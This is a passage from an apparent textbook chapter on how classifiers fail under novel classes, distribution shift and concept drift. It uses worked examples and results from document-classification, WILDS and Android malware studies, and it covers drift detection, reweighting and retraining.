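Suppose a system receives 1,000 inputs, of which 50 belong to novel classes, and its network is 96% accurate on the other 950. It classifies 912 inputs correctly, so its overall accuracy is 91.2%. Novel inputs are 5% of the total but cause 50 of the 88 errors. Even a network that made no mistakes on known classes couldn't exceed 95% overall. The test set contains only known classes, so test accuracy doesn't reflect the errors on novel inputs.

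Rejecting low-confidence answers removes some of the errors. If 40% of the novel inputs pass the confidence threshold, the system accepts 20 answers that are certain to be wrong. Suppose that, for the known classes, the threshold passes 880 of the 912 right answers and 20 of the 38 wrong ones. The system then accepts 920 answers, of which 95.7% are right. It rejects 32 right answers and 48 wrong ones, and half of the 40 remaining errors come from novel inputs.

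The result also depends on how common novel inputs are. If 200 of the 1,000 inputs were novel, and the network and threshold worked as before, the system would accept 80 novel inputs, all misclassified, and only about 88% of its accepted answers would be right.

### How shared features produce a confident answer

A new object can have many of the features that raise a known class's logit. A 40 km/h sign has the red ring and final zero of all eight speed limits on the list. Suppose these two features add 8 to the logit of each speed limit and nothing to the other 35 classes. From these features alone, the speed limits share more than 99% of the probability. If the shape of the digit 4 adds a further 4 to only the 60 km/h logit, the confidence in "60" is about 0.89.

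Henzinger and colleagues took a network trained on two kinds of handwritten digit and recorded the range of values that each produced near the end of the network. They then gave the network a third kind of digit. In their two-dimensional plot, most of the new digits fell outside both ranges, but three fell inside one of them. A monitor that checks only the two plotted values would not flag those three.

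Different networks can assign the same new object to different classes. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Performance on Document Image Classifiers*, Larson, Lim and colleagues (2022) gave six classifiers documents that belonged to none of the 16 categories they had learned. Most of the classifiers used the labels "advertisement", "presentation", "scientific publication" and "resume" comparatively often, perhaps because many of the new documents look like documents in those categories. But any two classifiers chose the same label for only 27% to 46% of the new documents, compared with 54% to 65% of unfamiliar documents that belonged to a known category.

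### Similar classes, dissimilar classes and new subtypes

A novel class that resembles a known one should be harder to reject than one that doesn't. For example, a traffic sign classifier that never learned the 40 speed limit sign is less likely to be confident about a picture of a dog than about a 40 sign, because the dog has no red ring. The CIFAR-10 networks that Hein and colleagues trained to be unsure about noise fit this pattern. The training sharply lowered their confidence on house numbers but not on CIFAR-100 pictures, which are more similar to those in CIFAR-10.

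The harm from an error depends on what the system does with the answer. A car that reads a 40 sign as 60 may speed up, while one that briefly classifies a dog as a road sign may discard the result because the "sign" is in the wrong place. The new classes that most resemble known ones can therefore be the hardest to detect and the most harmful.

A new subtype of a known class differs from an object of an unknown class because the network already has a correct label for it. If the label is "dog", the network may well classify an unseen breed correctly, and collecting pictures of more breeds could help. If the labels are breeds, none of them fits an unseen breed, and the only remedies are to reject the animal or add a label. Rejecting every unfamiliar-looking animal would prevent a certain error when the labels are breeds, but might discard a correct answer when the label is "dog".

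Telling a subtype from a new class requires knowing what each label covers, and some datasets don't define their labels. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) found this problem in work on RVL-CDIP, the standard benchmark for sorting documents. Its creators never published definitions of its categories. Gu and colleagues (2023) used receipts as documents outside the benchmark's categories, and Sheikh and colleagues (2025) used business cards. But RVL-CDIP already includes receipts under "budget" and business cards under "resume". A classifier that gave them those labels would be right, but the tests would count its answer as a failure to reject.

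### Open-set recognition

The same-distribution assumption is also called the *closed-set assumption*, because it implies that every input belongs to a class seen in training. *Open-set recognition* drops this assumption. As Salehi and colleagues describe it, researchers train a system on K of a dataset's N classes and test it on all N. The system must label inputs from the K known classes correctly, and detect and reject inputs from the others. With the German signs, for example, they could train on 30 classes and use the other 13 as unknowns.

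Rejecting doubtful answers in general is usually called selective classification. It includes cases where the network has learned the right class but can't distinguish it from another, such as a smudged speed limit sign that could be a 30 or an 80. Open-set recognition adds the case where the network never learned the right class. A confidence threshold treats the two cases alike, although a clearer picture would help only with the smudged sign.

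OpenMax, from 2016, is the earliest open-set method in Salehi and colleagues' list of notable deep-learning work. It measures how far an input's activations lie from the average for each known class, and uses extreme-value statistics to judge whether that distance is unusual. It then moves part of the score from the known classes to an added "unknown" class. OpenMax doesn't require examples of unknown objects, but a 40 sign with activations close to the average for 60 signs would probably still pass as a 60.

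Tests of open-set recognition usually take their unknown classes from the same dataset as the known ones, so the two tend to be similar. Tests of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection more often take their unknowns from a different dataset. A method can therefore look better in OOD tests just because the unknowns are easier to tell apart from the known classes.

### Documents outside the sixteen categories

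The RVL-CDIP dataset contains 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as letters, invoices and resumes. The pages come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, and none is more recent than 2006. Larson and colleagues built two test sets to see how classifiers trained on these pages handle other documents.

*RVL-CDIP-O* contains documents that belong to none of the 16 categories, including court filings, instructional guides, sheet music, timelines and schedules. *RVL-CDIP-N* contains 1,002 documents that belong to one of the categories but come from newer and more varied sources. Larson and colleagues studied many samples of each category to learn what it covered, then searched the web and DocumentCloud, a public repository of mostly government and legal documents. They kept the first page of each document and matched the benchmark's image size. RVL-CDIP-O had 3,415 documents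 in the 2022 paper, while Larson and Leach count 2,915.

Larson and Leach set each classifier's confidence threshold so that it accepted 95% of the documents it was supposed to classify, then counted how many RVL-CDIP-O documents also passed. They did this twice, setting the threshold once with the original test pages and once with RVL-CDIP-N.

| Classifier | Input | RVL-CDIP-O accepted, threshold set on original test pages | RVL-CDIP-O accepted, threshold set on RVL-CDIP-N |
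|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Image | 67.1% | 92.5% |
| DiT-base | Image | 57.8% | 84.6% |
| Donut | Image | 41.2% | 83.4% |
| BERT | Text | 82.9% | 75.2% |
| LayoutLM | Text and its position | 58.1% | 67.6% |
| LayoutLMv3 | Text, position and image | 53.7% | 79.1% |

The last column is closer to real use, because a company sorting its mail today mostly receives documents unlike old tobacco files. LayoutLM had the lowest acceptance rate in that column among the 13 trained classifiers. If 50 of 1,000 documents were novel, LayoutLM would accept about 34 of them and ResNet-50 about 46. The 40% in the worked example above is therefore optimistic for this task. These rates describe the documents the researchers collected, so a company with different mail could see higher or lower rates.

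The nine classifiers whose confidence Larson and Leach report were also confident in absolute terms. Their average confidence on RVL-CDIP-O ranged from 0.82 to 0.93, although every label was wrong. A classifier that gave all 16 categories equal probability would have a confidence of 0.06.

Larson and Leach think the image classifiers assign high confidence to pages that look like the old scans. New documents look different whether or not they belong to a known category, so confidence no longer separates the two groups. The text classifiers don't use the page's appearance, and they separated known from novel documents about equally well in both settings. But in an earlier experiment, Larson and colleagues added simulated scanner noise to the new documents and found no consistent effect on accuracy. If appearance is the cause, other features probably matter too, such as layout or the identification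 codes stamped on most of the tobacco pages.

Larson and Leach found that about 10.5% of the benchmark's labels were wrong, and they retrained the classifiers on corrected labels. Accuracy on RVL-CDIP-N rose from 61–71% to 73–87% for the image classifiers, and from 83.7% to 97.2% for LayoutLMv3. All nine classifiers also became more confident on RVL-CDIP-O, where no answer can be right. Confidence usually rose more on RVL-CDIP-N, so confidence thresholds separated the two sets somewhat better. LayoutLMv3 accepted 59.5% of novel documents, down from 79.1%, but ResNet-50 still accepted 91.9%, down from 92.5%.

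### When the label list is text

Vision-language models can classify pictures without a fixed list of labels. The kind researchers use most for classification follows CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Such a model has one network that turns a picture into a list of numbers and another that does the same for a phrase. Training on many captioned pictures makes the numbers for a picture similar to those for its caption. To classify a picture, the user supplies phrases such as "a photo of a stop sign", and the model returns the phrase whose numbers are most similar to the picture's. The user can add a class by adding a phrase, without retraining the model.

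A model may be able to recognise an object that is missing from its list of phrases. Suppose a picture of a kangaroo has a similarity of 0.30 with "a photo of a kangaroo", 0.12 with "a photo of a stop sign" and 0.10 with "a photo of a speed limit sign". The model multiplies the similarities by a learned factor, here 100, and applies softmax. If the list contains only the two signs, the logits are 12 and 10, and the model returns "stop sign" with a confidence of 0.88. If the user adds the kangaroo phrase, its logit is 30 and it gets almost all the probability. The error in the first case comes entirely from the list. If the model couldn't recognise kangaroos, adding the phrase might not help.

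On the document task, such models were better at rejecting novel documents than the trained classifiers, provided the documents from known classes were modern too. SigLIP 2, a CLIP-style model that Larson and Leach didn't train on RVL-CDIP, labelled 93.1% of RVL-CDIP-N correctly. It accepted 37.0% of the novel documents when its threshold was set on that collection, and 92.9% when the threshold was set on the old tobacco pages. It labelled only 54% of the tobacco pages correctly and often gave them low confidence scores, so a threshold low enough to keep 95% of them also accepted nearly all the novel documents.

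A text list of categories can also include "none of the above". Larson and Leach offered this option to four language models that read the text of each RVL-CDIP-O page. They tried three prompts that described the categories differently, and all four models did best with the one that gave general dictionary definitions.

| Language model | Novel documents rejected, depending on the prompt |
|---|---|
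| Llama 4 Maverick | 3–8% |
| Mistral 7B | 8–20% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 37–59% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 51–64% |

These models date from 2023 to 2025, so newer ones may do better. Larson and Leach didn't measure how often the models chose "none of the above" for documents that did belong to a category, and a model that rejected everything would score 100% on this test. They also counted made-up labels as rejections. These were more than half of Mistral 7B's rejections, most often "legal document" and "educational material". In those cases the model could often describe the document, but none of the listed categories fit it.

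### What vision-language models still fail to recognise

*What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces OODConceptBench, a benchmark for finding which things a model can't match to their names even when the list of names can include anything. It has 560 short phrases, 80 in each of seven categories. The researchers collected pictures for the phrases from web searches and image generators, then removed those that resembled common or rare ImageNet categories. The remaining 30,752 pictures form L1. A harder subset, L2, contains the 14,285 pictures that one CLIP model matched poorly to their assigned phrase.

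Luo and colleagues count a concept as recognised if the similarity between the picture and the concept's phrase exceeds a threshold, set separately for each model. To set it, they recorded the highest similarity to any phrase for each of 2,000 ordinary pictures of digits, pets and everyday things. The threshold is the 1,901st lowest of these values, so only about 5% of such pictures would exceed it for any phrase.

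They tested 37 CLIP-style models released between 2021 and 2025. On L1, the weakest model recognised 1.3% of the concepts and the strongest 79.8%. On L2, the lowest and highest rates were 0.5% and 59.6%. The averages by category were:

| Category | L1, all models | L2, all models | L2, 2025 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained or texture | 57.4% | 24.6% | 28.2% |
| Time-lagged (concepts that change over time) | 42.9% | 30.9% | 43.8% |
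| Cultural blindspots | 69.9% | 38.9% | 38.5% |
| Environmental shift | 67.5% | 42.6% | 50.8% |
| Viewpoint or scale | 67.5% | 47.2% | 57.2% |
| Typographic conflict (text contradicts the picture) | 79.0% | 53.5% | 62.8% |
| Synthetic or fictional | 84.1% | 68.9% | 86.0% |

Average recognition on L2 rose from 22.8% for the 2021 models to 52.4% for the 2025 models, but it fell from 48.4% in 2022 to 41.1% in 2023. Part of that fall comes from two weak 2023 models, which scored 0.5% and 10.6%. Without them the 2023 average would be 46.2%. Only four of the models date from 2025, all from the SigLIP 2 family, so the 2025 average may reflect that family more than the year.

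The L2 figures probably exaggerate the failures. Luo and colleagues checked the pictures by hand for broken or unreadable files but kept the phrases that the searches had assigned. If a search returned the wrong object, the picture would match its phrase poorly and be more likely to end up in L2, even though a model would be right to give it a low similarity. Web pictures make up 48% of L1 and 62% of L2, which is consistent with mislabeling, although they may also just be harder than generated ones.

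A model could also rank the correct phrase above all the others and still fall short of the threshold, so the threshold does not measure classification. Some of the categories, such as viewpoint and environmental shift, seem to test familiar things in unusual conditions as well as unfamiliar concepts.

The benchmark shows that a model's confidence over an unrelated list of labels reveals little about whether it recognises an object. Luo and colleagues computed confidence with a collection of pet pictures as the known data. Average confidence was 0.547 on the pets, 0.263 on L1 and 0.261 on L2. The L1 and L2 averages are almost the same, although all 37 models recognised fewer of the concepts in L2. Low confidence can suggest that the right label is missing from the list, but it can't show whether adding the label would help.

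## Changes of place, population and time

Most inputs that a deployed network receives belong to a class it has learned, so one of its possible outputs is correct. The network may still make more errors than it did in testing, because the inputs come from a different town, a different group of patients or a later year than the training data. These extra errors can have several causes, and the cause determines whether more data, a new threshold or new labels would help.

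### Rare cases become common

A test score is an average over different kinds of input. Suppose a road sign classifier is right on 98% of daytime pictures and 70% of night pictures, and 5% of the test pictures were taken at night. Its test accuracy is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.70, or about 97%. The same classifier is right on only about 76% of pictures in a delivery van that drives at night 80% of the time.

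Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) call this *subpopulation shift* in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts taken from real applications. On one of these datasets, a network trained to detect toxic online comments classified 92.2% of comments correctly on average, but only 56.0% for the worst-performing demographic group.

Average accuracy can also understate the failure when whole classes are rare. On the WILDS photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6% when the cameras were new, but the average *F1 score*, which gives each species equal weight, fell from 47.0 to 31.0 out of 100. For ocelots, for example, F1 is the harmonic mean of *precision*, the share of "ocelot" answers that are right, and *recall*, the share of ocelots that the network finds, so it is low if either of them is low. About a third of the photographs contain no animal,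 and a network can keep a decent accuracy by classifying those correctly while it misses most of the rare species.

### A shortcut stops working

Some features predict the label in the training data but have no lasting connection with it. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) formalizes this by splitting the input x into core features x^c and spurious features x^s. P(x^s|y) changes between training and use, while P(x^c|y) stays the same. A network that relies on x^s has learned a *shortcut*.

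Suppose a network has to tell 30 signs from 80 signs in blurry pictures, and both signs are equally common. The digits indicate the right answer 90% of the time. In the training data, buildings stand behind 95% of the 30 signs and 5% of the 80 signs, so the background indicates the right answer 95% of the time. If the two clues are wrong independently of each other, the best way to combine them is to add their log-odds, which are ln 19 = 2.94 for the background and ln 9 = 2.20 for the digits. The background's log-odds are larger, so the best possible network for these data always gives the answer the background indicates, even when the digits indicate the other one, and is right 95% of the time.

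When the car moves to a region where buildings stand behind half the signs of each kind, the network's accuracy falls to 50%, no better than guessing. A network that used only the digits would still be right 90% of the time, but its developers would probably have rejected it because it would have scored five points lower on the original test.

Koh and colleagues suspect something similar in the wildlife photographs, where a network can learn to associate a species with the scenery around one camera. Malware detectors can learn shortcuts too. If the malicious apps in a training set are older than the harmless ones, a detector can treat any recently introduced Android function as a sign that an app is harmless (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, *TESSERACT*, 2018).

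### Classes become more or less common

A medical test that correctly flags 90% of ill people has a *sensitivity* of 90%, and one that correctly clears 90% of healthy people has a *specificity* of 90%. Suppose a hospital develops such a test in a specialist clinic, where 20% of patients have the disease, and then uses it to screen the general population, where 2% do. For every 1,000 people:

| | Clinic | Screening |
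|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Ill people flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Healthy people flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Share of flagged people who are ill | 69% | 16% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The share of flagged people who are ill is the *positive predictive value*, or precision. It falls from 69% to 16%, although the model hasn't changed and its accuracy is still 90%. A doctor who learned in the clinic to trust a positive result would be wrong about five out of six people flagged in the screening programme. In practice, the sensitivity might also fall, because screening finds more people in the early stages of a disease. The shift would then no longer be a pure label shift.

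Pendlebury and colleagues removed harmless apps from a malware test set until the share of malicious apps rose from 10% to 90%. One detector's F1 score rose from 0.30 to 0.96. The detector caught the same malicious apps as before, but there were far fewer harmless ones for it to flag by mistake.

### The right answer changes

Koh and colleagues note that many shifts in medicine are concept drifts, caused by changes in clinical procedures or in the definition of the label. Suppose a new guideline widens the definition of a disease, moving 5% of patients from "healthy" to "ill", and that a network was 96% accurate under the old definition, both on these patients and on the rest. Its accuracy on the reclassified patients falls to 4%, and its overall accuracy falls to 0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.04, or 91.4%. A network that had learned the old definition perfectly would be wrong about every reclassified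 patient. Training on more data from before the change would only reinforce the old answers.

### Tissue slides from a fifth hospital

Camelyon17, one of the WILDS datasets, is a controlled test of a change of place. It has about 450,000 small images of lymph node tissue, cut from 50 microscope slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The network has to classify each image by whether its centre contains tumour tissue. In half the images it does, so guessing would score 50%.

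Koh and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121, a standard image network, on slides from three hospitals. They used slides from a fourth hospital to choose the settings and slides from a fifth for the final test, and averaged the results over ten training runs.

| Source of the images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The three training hospitals (images held back from training) | 93.2% |
| The fourth hospital | 84.9% |
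| The fifth hospital | 70.3% |

To check whether the fifth hospital's slides were simply harder to classify, Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so unfamiliarity accounts for at least 11.9 points of the drop. The main difference between the hospitals is how they stain their tissue. An earlier group, using a different version of the same slides, closed the gap by varying the stain colours during training.

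The 23-point drop is probably larger than a typical hospital would see, because Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital for the final test for its unusually distinctive images. The 93.2% may also be inflated, because it was measured on images from the same 30 slides as the training images. WILDS also contains only datasets in which the shift substantially reduced performance. Koh and colleagues examined several others, including one on recognising objects from cars in different locations, but left them out because performance hardly dropped.

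They also found a large difference in performance between groups that had nothing to do with shift. Models that predicted whether a pedestrian stopped by the New York police was carrying a weapon did much worse for some racial groups and locations than for others. Training specifically on those groups didn't help. The likely reason is that the records for those groups were noisier, perhaps because of biased policing.

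The data a model receives can also change while it stays in the same hospital. Koh and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which performance dropped when the data came from a new electronic health record system, and they note that the COVID-19 epidemic changed what chest X-rays looked like. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in software that finds polyps during bowel examinations. A change of medical centre or lighting significantly reduced the detection rate, even though the developers had used training procedures meant to prevent this.

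### Malware in order of date

Malware detectors are unusually good for studying change over time, because researchers can date each app and malware authors keep writing new malware. Pendlebury and colleagues collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about a tenth of them malicious. They counted an app as malicious if at least four antivirus programs flagged it and as harmless if none did.

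The researchers first tested two published detectors in the usual way, by splitting the apps at random into ten parts, training on nine and testing on the tenth, and repeating this for each part. Drebin, which uses features such as the permissions an app requests, had an F1 score of 0.91. MaMaDroid, which uses the pattern of calls between an app's functions, scored 0.83. They then trained both detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016. Drebin's score fell to 0.58 and MaMaDroid's to 0.32.

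Much of the difference arises because malware comes in families of close variants. A random split usually puts some members of each family in the training set, so the detector has already learned from near-copies of the apps in the test set. Once deployed, it is used on families that did not exist when it was trained. *LAMDA* (2025), a collection of over a million Android apps, contains 1,380 malware families and 150,000 other samples, each the only one of its kind.

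Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in an extended version of *TESSERACT*, tracked the decay over four years using 259,230 apps. They trained Drebin and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features, on apps from 2014 and compared the two.

| Test | Drebin, F1 | DeepDrebin, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random split, all years | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
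| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

The 2018 paper covered only the first two test years, and the neural network seemed the most robust of its three detectors. That advantage disappeared with two more years of data.

Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) extended the period to 2025 in *McNdroid*. They trained six kinds of detector on apps from 2013, using features that can be read without running the app. F1 scores were 88–92 out of 100 on apps from 2014, 39–44 on apps from 2016–2017, and 28–36 on apps from 2018–2025. Scores varied widely from year to year, and some detectors did slightly better in later years than in earlier ones.

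The detectors could still partly distinguish malicious apps from harmless ones. For LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, F1 fell from 91.6 to 35.7, but the chance that it gave a random malicious app a higher score than a random harmless one fell only from 98.4% to 84.0%. Some of the drop in F1 may therefore come from a cutoff that no longer suits the scores, or from changes in the share of malicious apps. A new cutoff might reverse part of the drop, but choosing one requires recent apps with reliable labels.

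### Does a better test score still help?

The best model on familiar data is often the best on shifted data too. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and tested them on both kinds of data. When they plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on familiar data, the points often lay almost on a straight line.

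The line is straight only on a *probit* scale, which stretches the differences near 0% and 100%. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the relation is

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data) = a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b

With a = 1 and b = −0.6, for example, every model would lose accuracy on shifted data, but better models would lose less. Models with 90%, 95% and 99% accuracy on familiar data would have 75%, 85% and 96% on shifted data, respectively.

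R², which is 1 when such a line fits perfectly, was 0.997 for a new collection of CIFAR-10-style pictures, 0.996 for a freshly collected ImageNet test set and 0.984 for satellite pictures from later years. Training for longer, using more of the same data or changing the size of the network moved models along the line but not off it.

The pattern fails for the tissue slides, where models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% on the fifth hospital. It also fails when random noise is added to CIFAR-10 pictures. For wildlife cameras, R² was only 0.536 among models trained from scratch. Shortcuts are one possible reason, because a network that relies on one can have higher accuracy on the original test and lower accuracy after the shift. Of the two road sign networks described above, one falls from 95% to 50% and the other stays at 90%.

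Even where the line holds, it is of limited use to someone who has just installed a model in a new place. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) explains that the fitted line can predict a model's accuracy on shifted data from its accuracy on familiar data. But fitting the line requires measuring the accuracy of several other models on the same shifted data, which takes labels. A hospital with enough labelled slides to do this could use them to test its own model directly.

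### What pretraining on the web has changed

Pretraining on a larger dataset doesn't always change the relation between a network's accuracy on data like its training set and its accuracy on unfamiliar data. Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet followed the same line as other networks for CIFAR-10 and satellite pictures, but a clearly different line for wildlife photographs. On the tissue slides, pretraining did not make accuracy at the fifth hospital any more predictable.

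A common test is to train a network on photographs and then show it cartoons or sketches of the same objects. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) notes that CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures from the web, does very well on such tests without training on their examples. It suggests that the tests are no longer hard enough for large models, possibly because similar pictures were in the pretraining data. Sketches of dogs are unfamiliar to a network trained only on photographs, but they are common on the web. A high score may therefore reflect a wider training set rather than a better ability to handle unfamiliar inputs.

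Training on web data changes which inputs are unfamiliar to a network, but some still are. SigLIP 2, the web-trained model in Larson and Leach's document tests, did well on modern documents but poorly on the old tobacco company pages. For a network trained on those pages, the modern documents are the unfamiliar ones.

Models trained on web data still learn shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models, Llama 3.2 11B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, on pictures in which a familiar shortcut gives the wrong answer. As the share of these pictures in the training data rose, both models did better on pictures with misleading shortcuts they had not been trained on, but worse on ordinary pictures. This suggests that some of their previous accuracy had come from shortcuts. Both models are small and more than a year old, so the largest current models may behave differently.

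### Why drift is hard to notice

A sudden drop in accuracy is hard to see in use because most inputs have no label, or get one too late. Pendlebury and colleagues cite research which found that antivirus programs take about a year to settle on a verdict about a new app. The same research estimated that an average company could label 80 apps a day by hand. At that rate, labelling one month's apps from Pendlebury and colleagues' test data, about 3,000, would take more than 37 days.

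The labels that do arrive may cover only the cases the model flagged. In the first two years of Kan and colleagues' test, Drebin's precision averaged 0.85 and its recall 0.49. It wrongly flagged 596 harmless apps and missed 3,716 malicious ones. Analysts who investigated only the flagged apps would have found most of the alarms justified and had no reason to suspect that about half the malware was getting through.

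Without labels, a monitor has to rely on surrogates, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues' term for measurements of the inputs or of the network's internal values that tend to change when accuracy does. But inputs can change without reducing accuracy. Kamol and colleagues found that the features of harmless apps drifted more than those of malicious ones, probably because programming tools and Android itself kept changing. A detector might remain accurate despite many of those changes.

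Concept drift can lower accuracy without changing how the inputs look. If a government gives an existing sign a new meaning, pictures of that sign stay the same. The network returns the same answers with the same confidence as before, so measuring either can't reveal that the answers are now wrong.

Several methods nevertheless estimate accuracy from unlabelled inputs. *ALSA* (2025) uses the logits, and its estimates were off by less than 10% on every dataset in its tests, while each of the older methods was off by more than that on at least one. The paper acknowledges that no method can guarantee a correct estimate under all conditions.

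### A drift test, step by step

The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks whether two batches of numbers could have come from the same distribution. A carmaker could use it on the brightness of road sign pictures as follows:

1. Take 1,000 pictures from the original test set and compute the average brightness of each, from 0 to 1.
2. Do the same for the latest 1,000 pictures from the road.
3. For each brightness level, find the share of each batch at or below it. Suppose 30% of the original pictures and 42% of the new ones have a brightness of 0.4 or less.
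4. Find the level at which the two shares differ most. Suppose it is 0.4, so the largest gap is 0.12.
5. Compare this gap with the one that chance alone would exceed only 5% of the time. For batches of n and m pictures, that is about 1.36 × √((n + m)/(nm)), which is 0.061 here. Since 0.12 is larger, the test reports a shift.

The result depends heavily on batch size. With 100 pictures in each batch, the limit is 0.19 and the test would miss the same shift. With 100,000, the limit is 0.006, so the test would report differences far too small to matter. The test measures how confident one can be that something changed, not how much harm the change does.

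Testing many features at once creates more false alarms. The malware detectors of Kamol and colleagues use 2,390 static features, so at the 5% level, chance alone could cause as many as 120 false alarms. Dividing the 5% by the number of features avoids this but raises the limit for two batches of 1,000 from 0.061 to about 0.107, so the test misses smaller shifts. Kamol and colleagues instead measured drift by averaging each feature's largest gap. For features based on the calls between an app's functions, the average rose from 0.0006 within 2013 to 0.14 in 2025.

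Tests that check one feature at a time can miss a change that causes a large drop in accuracy. In the example with the blurry signs, buildings stand behind half of all signs both before and after the move, and the digits look like "30" half the time in both regions. Each feature has the same distribution as before, yet accuracy falls from 95% to 50% after the move. The change is in how often the two clues agree, which falls from 86% to 50%. Testing combinations of features could detect this, but there are too many combinations to check them all.

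### Reweighting

If the new conditions were rare in the training data, developers can give those examples more weight. Under covariate shift, the right weight for an input is P_new(x)/P_train(x). For the delivery van, night pictures go from 5% to 80% of the total, so each gets a weight of 16 and each daytime picture gets 0.21. The network then trains as if its pictures came from a typical night's driving. But if the training set contains only 50 night pictures, the network may memorise them. If it contains none, there is nothing to reweight, as with a hospital whose slides were not in the training data.

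When developers don't know what mixture of groups a network will encounter, they can focus training on whichever group has the highest loss. This method, called Group DRO, raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of online comments from 56.0% to 70.0%, still far below the 92.2% average accuracy of ordinary training. It didn't help on the tissue slides, where accuracy at the fifth hospital was 68.4% compared with 70.3% for ordinary training. Two methods that try to make a network's features similar or equally useful across hospitals did worse, at 59.5% and 64.2%. On the wildlife photographs, giving every species equal weight in training lowered the average F1 score from 31.0 to 26.2.

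Changing the mix of classes in the training data can improve a classifier's F1 score but also produce more false positives. When Pendlebury and colleagues increased the share of malware in MaMaDroid's training data from 10% to 50%, its F1 score rose from 0.32 to 0.53, but the number of harmless apps it flagged also rose, from 274 to 4,160.

Label shift can be corrected more exactly, without new labels. The medical test flags 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy ones, so if a share p of the population is ill, it flags a share 0.1 + 0.8p. In the screening programme it flags 11.6% of people, which gives p = (0.116 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.02, the true figure. The hospital can then correct the model's probabilities by multiplying the odds of disease by (0.02/0.98)/(0.20/0.80), or 0.082. A probability of 0.69 becomes 0.16, which matches the table.

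The correction fails if anything else has changed. Suppose the screening centre uses a different scanner, which lowers the specificity from 90% to 85%. The test now flags 16.5% of people, and the formula gives an illness rate of 8%, four times the true rate. The flag rate alone doesn't show whether there are more ill people or more false alarms.

Shortcuts are harder to correct because the examples that expose them are scarce by definition. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared several correction methods and found that the corrected models did much worse on test data than on the validation data used to choose their settings. In all but one of its datasets, only two examples represented the minority groups, such as signs reading "80" with buildings behind them. A model that guesses at random between two classes has a one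 in four chance of getting both examples right. Someone who tries 20 such models will almost certainly find at least one that does, and may mistake it for a successful correction.

### Retraining

New labelled data are the most direct remedy, and even a small amount can help a lot. A single labelled slide from the fifth hospital raised accuracy by 12 points. For malware detection, Pendlebury and colleagues simulated monthly retraining over the two test years, labelling either all the new apps or only those the detector classified with the least confidence.

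| Share of new apps labelled | Apps labelled | Drebin, F1 | MaMaDroid, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 7,189 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Labelling 1% of the apps gave Drebin more than half of the possible improvement. But even with every app labelled, both detectors scored well below their results on random splits. These results are probably optimistic, because each month the simulation used settled labels that would have taken about a year to become reliable in practice.

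Retraining also seems to become less effective over longer periods. Kamol and colleagues tested a method that chooses 400 apps a month for labelling and retrains on them. Its F1 score was 96 in 2014, 87 in 2016–2017 and 71 in 2018–2025. That is far better than no retraining. The score of a different adaptation method, CADE, fell from 92 to 21.

Labeling only the most uncertain inputs misses any new malware family that the detector confidently classifies as harmless, so the detector doesn't learn about it. After a concept drift, some labels in the old training data are also wrong. Discarding the old data removes those labels, but it also removes examples of rare cases that the network still needs.

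### Adapting in use

*Test-time adaptation* adjusts a network to new inputs as they arrive, without labels. One simple version changes batch normalisation, which subtracts each feature's average and divides by its standard deviation. The adaptive network recomputes both statistics on the latest batch, whereas an ordinary network uses the values from training.

Suppose one feature of tissue images is about 2 for healthy tissue and 6 for tumours, and the training data contain equal numbers of each. The average is 4, so a network that subtracts the average puts healthy tissue at −2 and tumours at +2, with the boundary at 0. If a new hospital's stain adds 3 to every value, healthy tissue moves to +1 and the network classifies it as tumour. Recomputing the average on a balanced batch from the new hospital gives 7, and subtracting 7 returns the two groups to −2 and +2.

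If the batch contains only healthy tissue, however, its average is 5. Subtracting 5 centres the healthy tissue on the boundary, so ordinary variation puts about half of it on the tumour side. The method corrects every change in the average as if the stain had caused it, so it makes errors when the number of tumours changes. Most hospital slides contain far more healthy tissue than tumour, so this is a realistic danger.

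Another common version adjusts the weights so that the network becomes more confident on the new inputs. This helps if most of its answers are already right, but if they are wrong, the network becomes more confident in its mistakes. Each update then starts from a slightly worse network than the last. No form of adaptation without labels can correct concept drift, because the inputs contain no information about the new answers.

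A network that keeps changing is also harder to monitor. A drift test on its internal features compares them with those from a reference batch, and each update can change the features even if the inputs stay the same. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest recalibrating the monitors of such systems at set intervals. But if the network has already gone wrong, recalibrating on recent data makes its faulty state the reference for later tests.

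## Sensor noise, blur and bad weather

A grainy, blurred or foggy picture of a 30 km/h sign still has a correct label, and a person can usually read it. Researchers classify fog and snow as either noise or distributional shift, but in image benchmarks, *corruption* means all such damage and "noise" means only random errors in individual pixels.

### From the sign to the network

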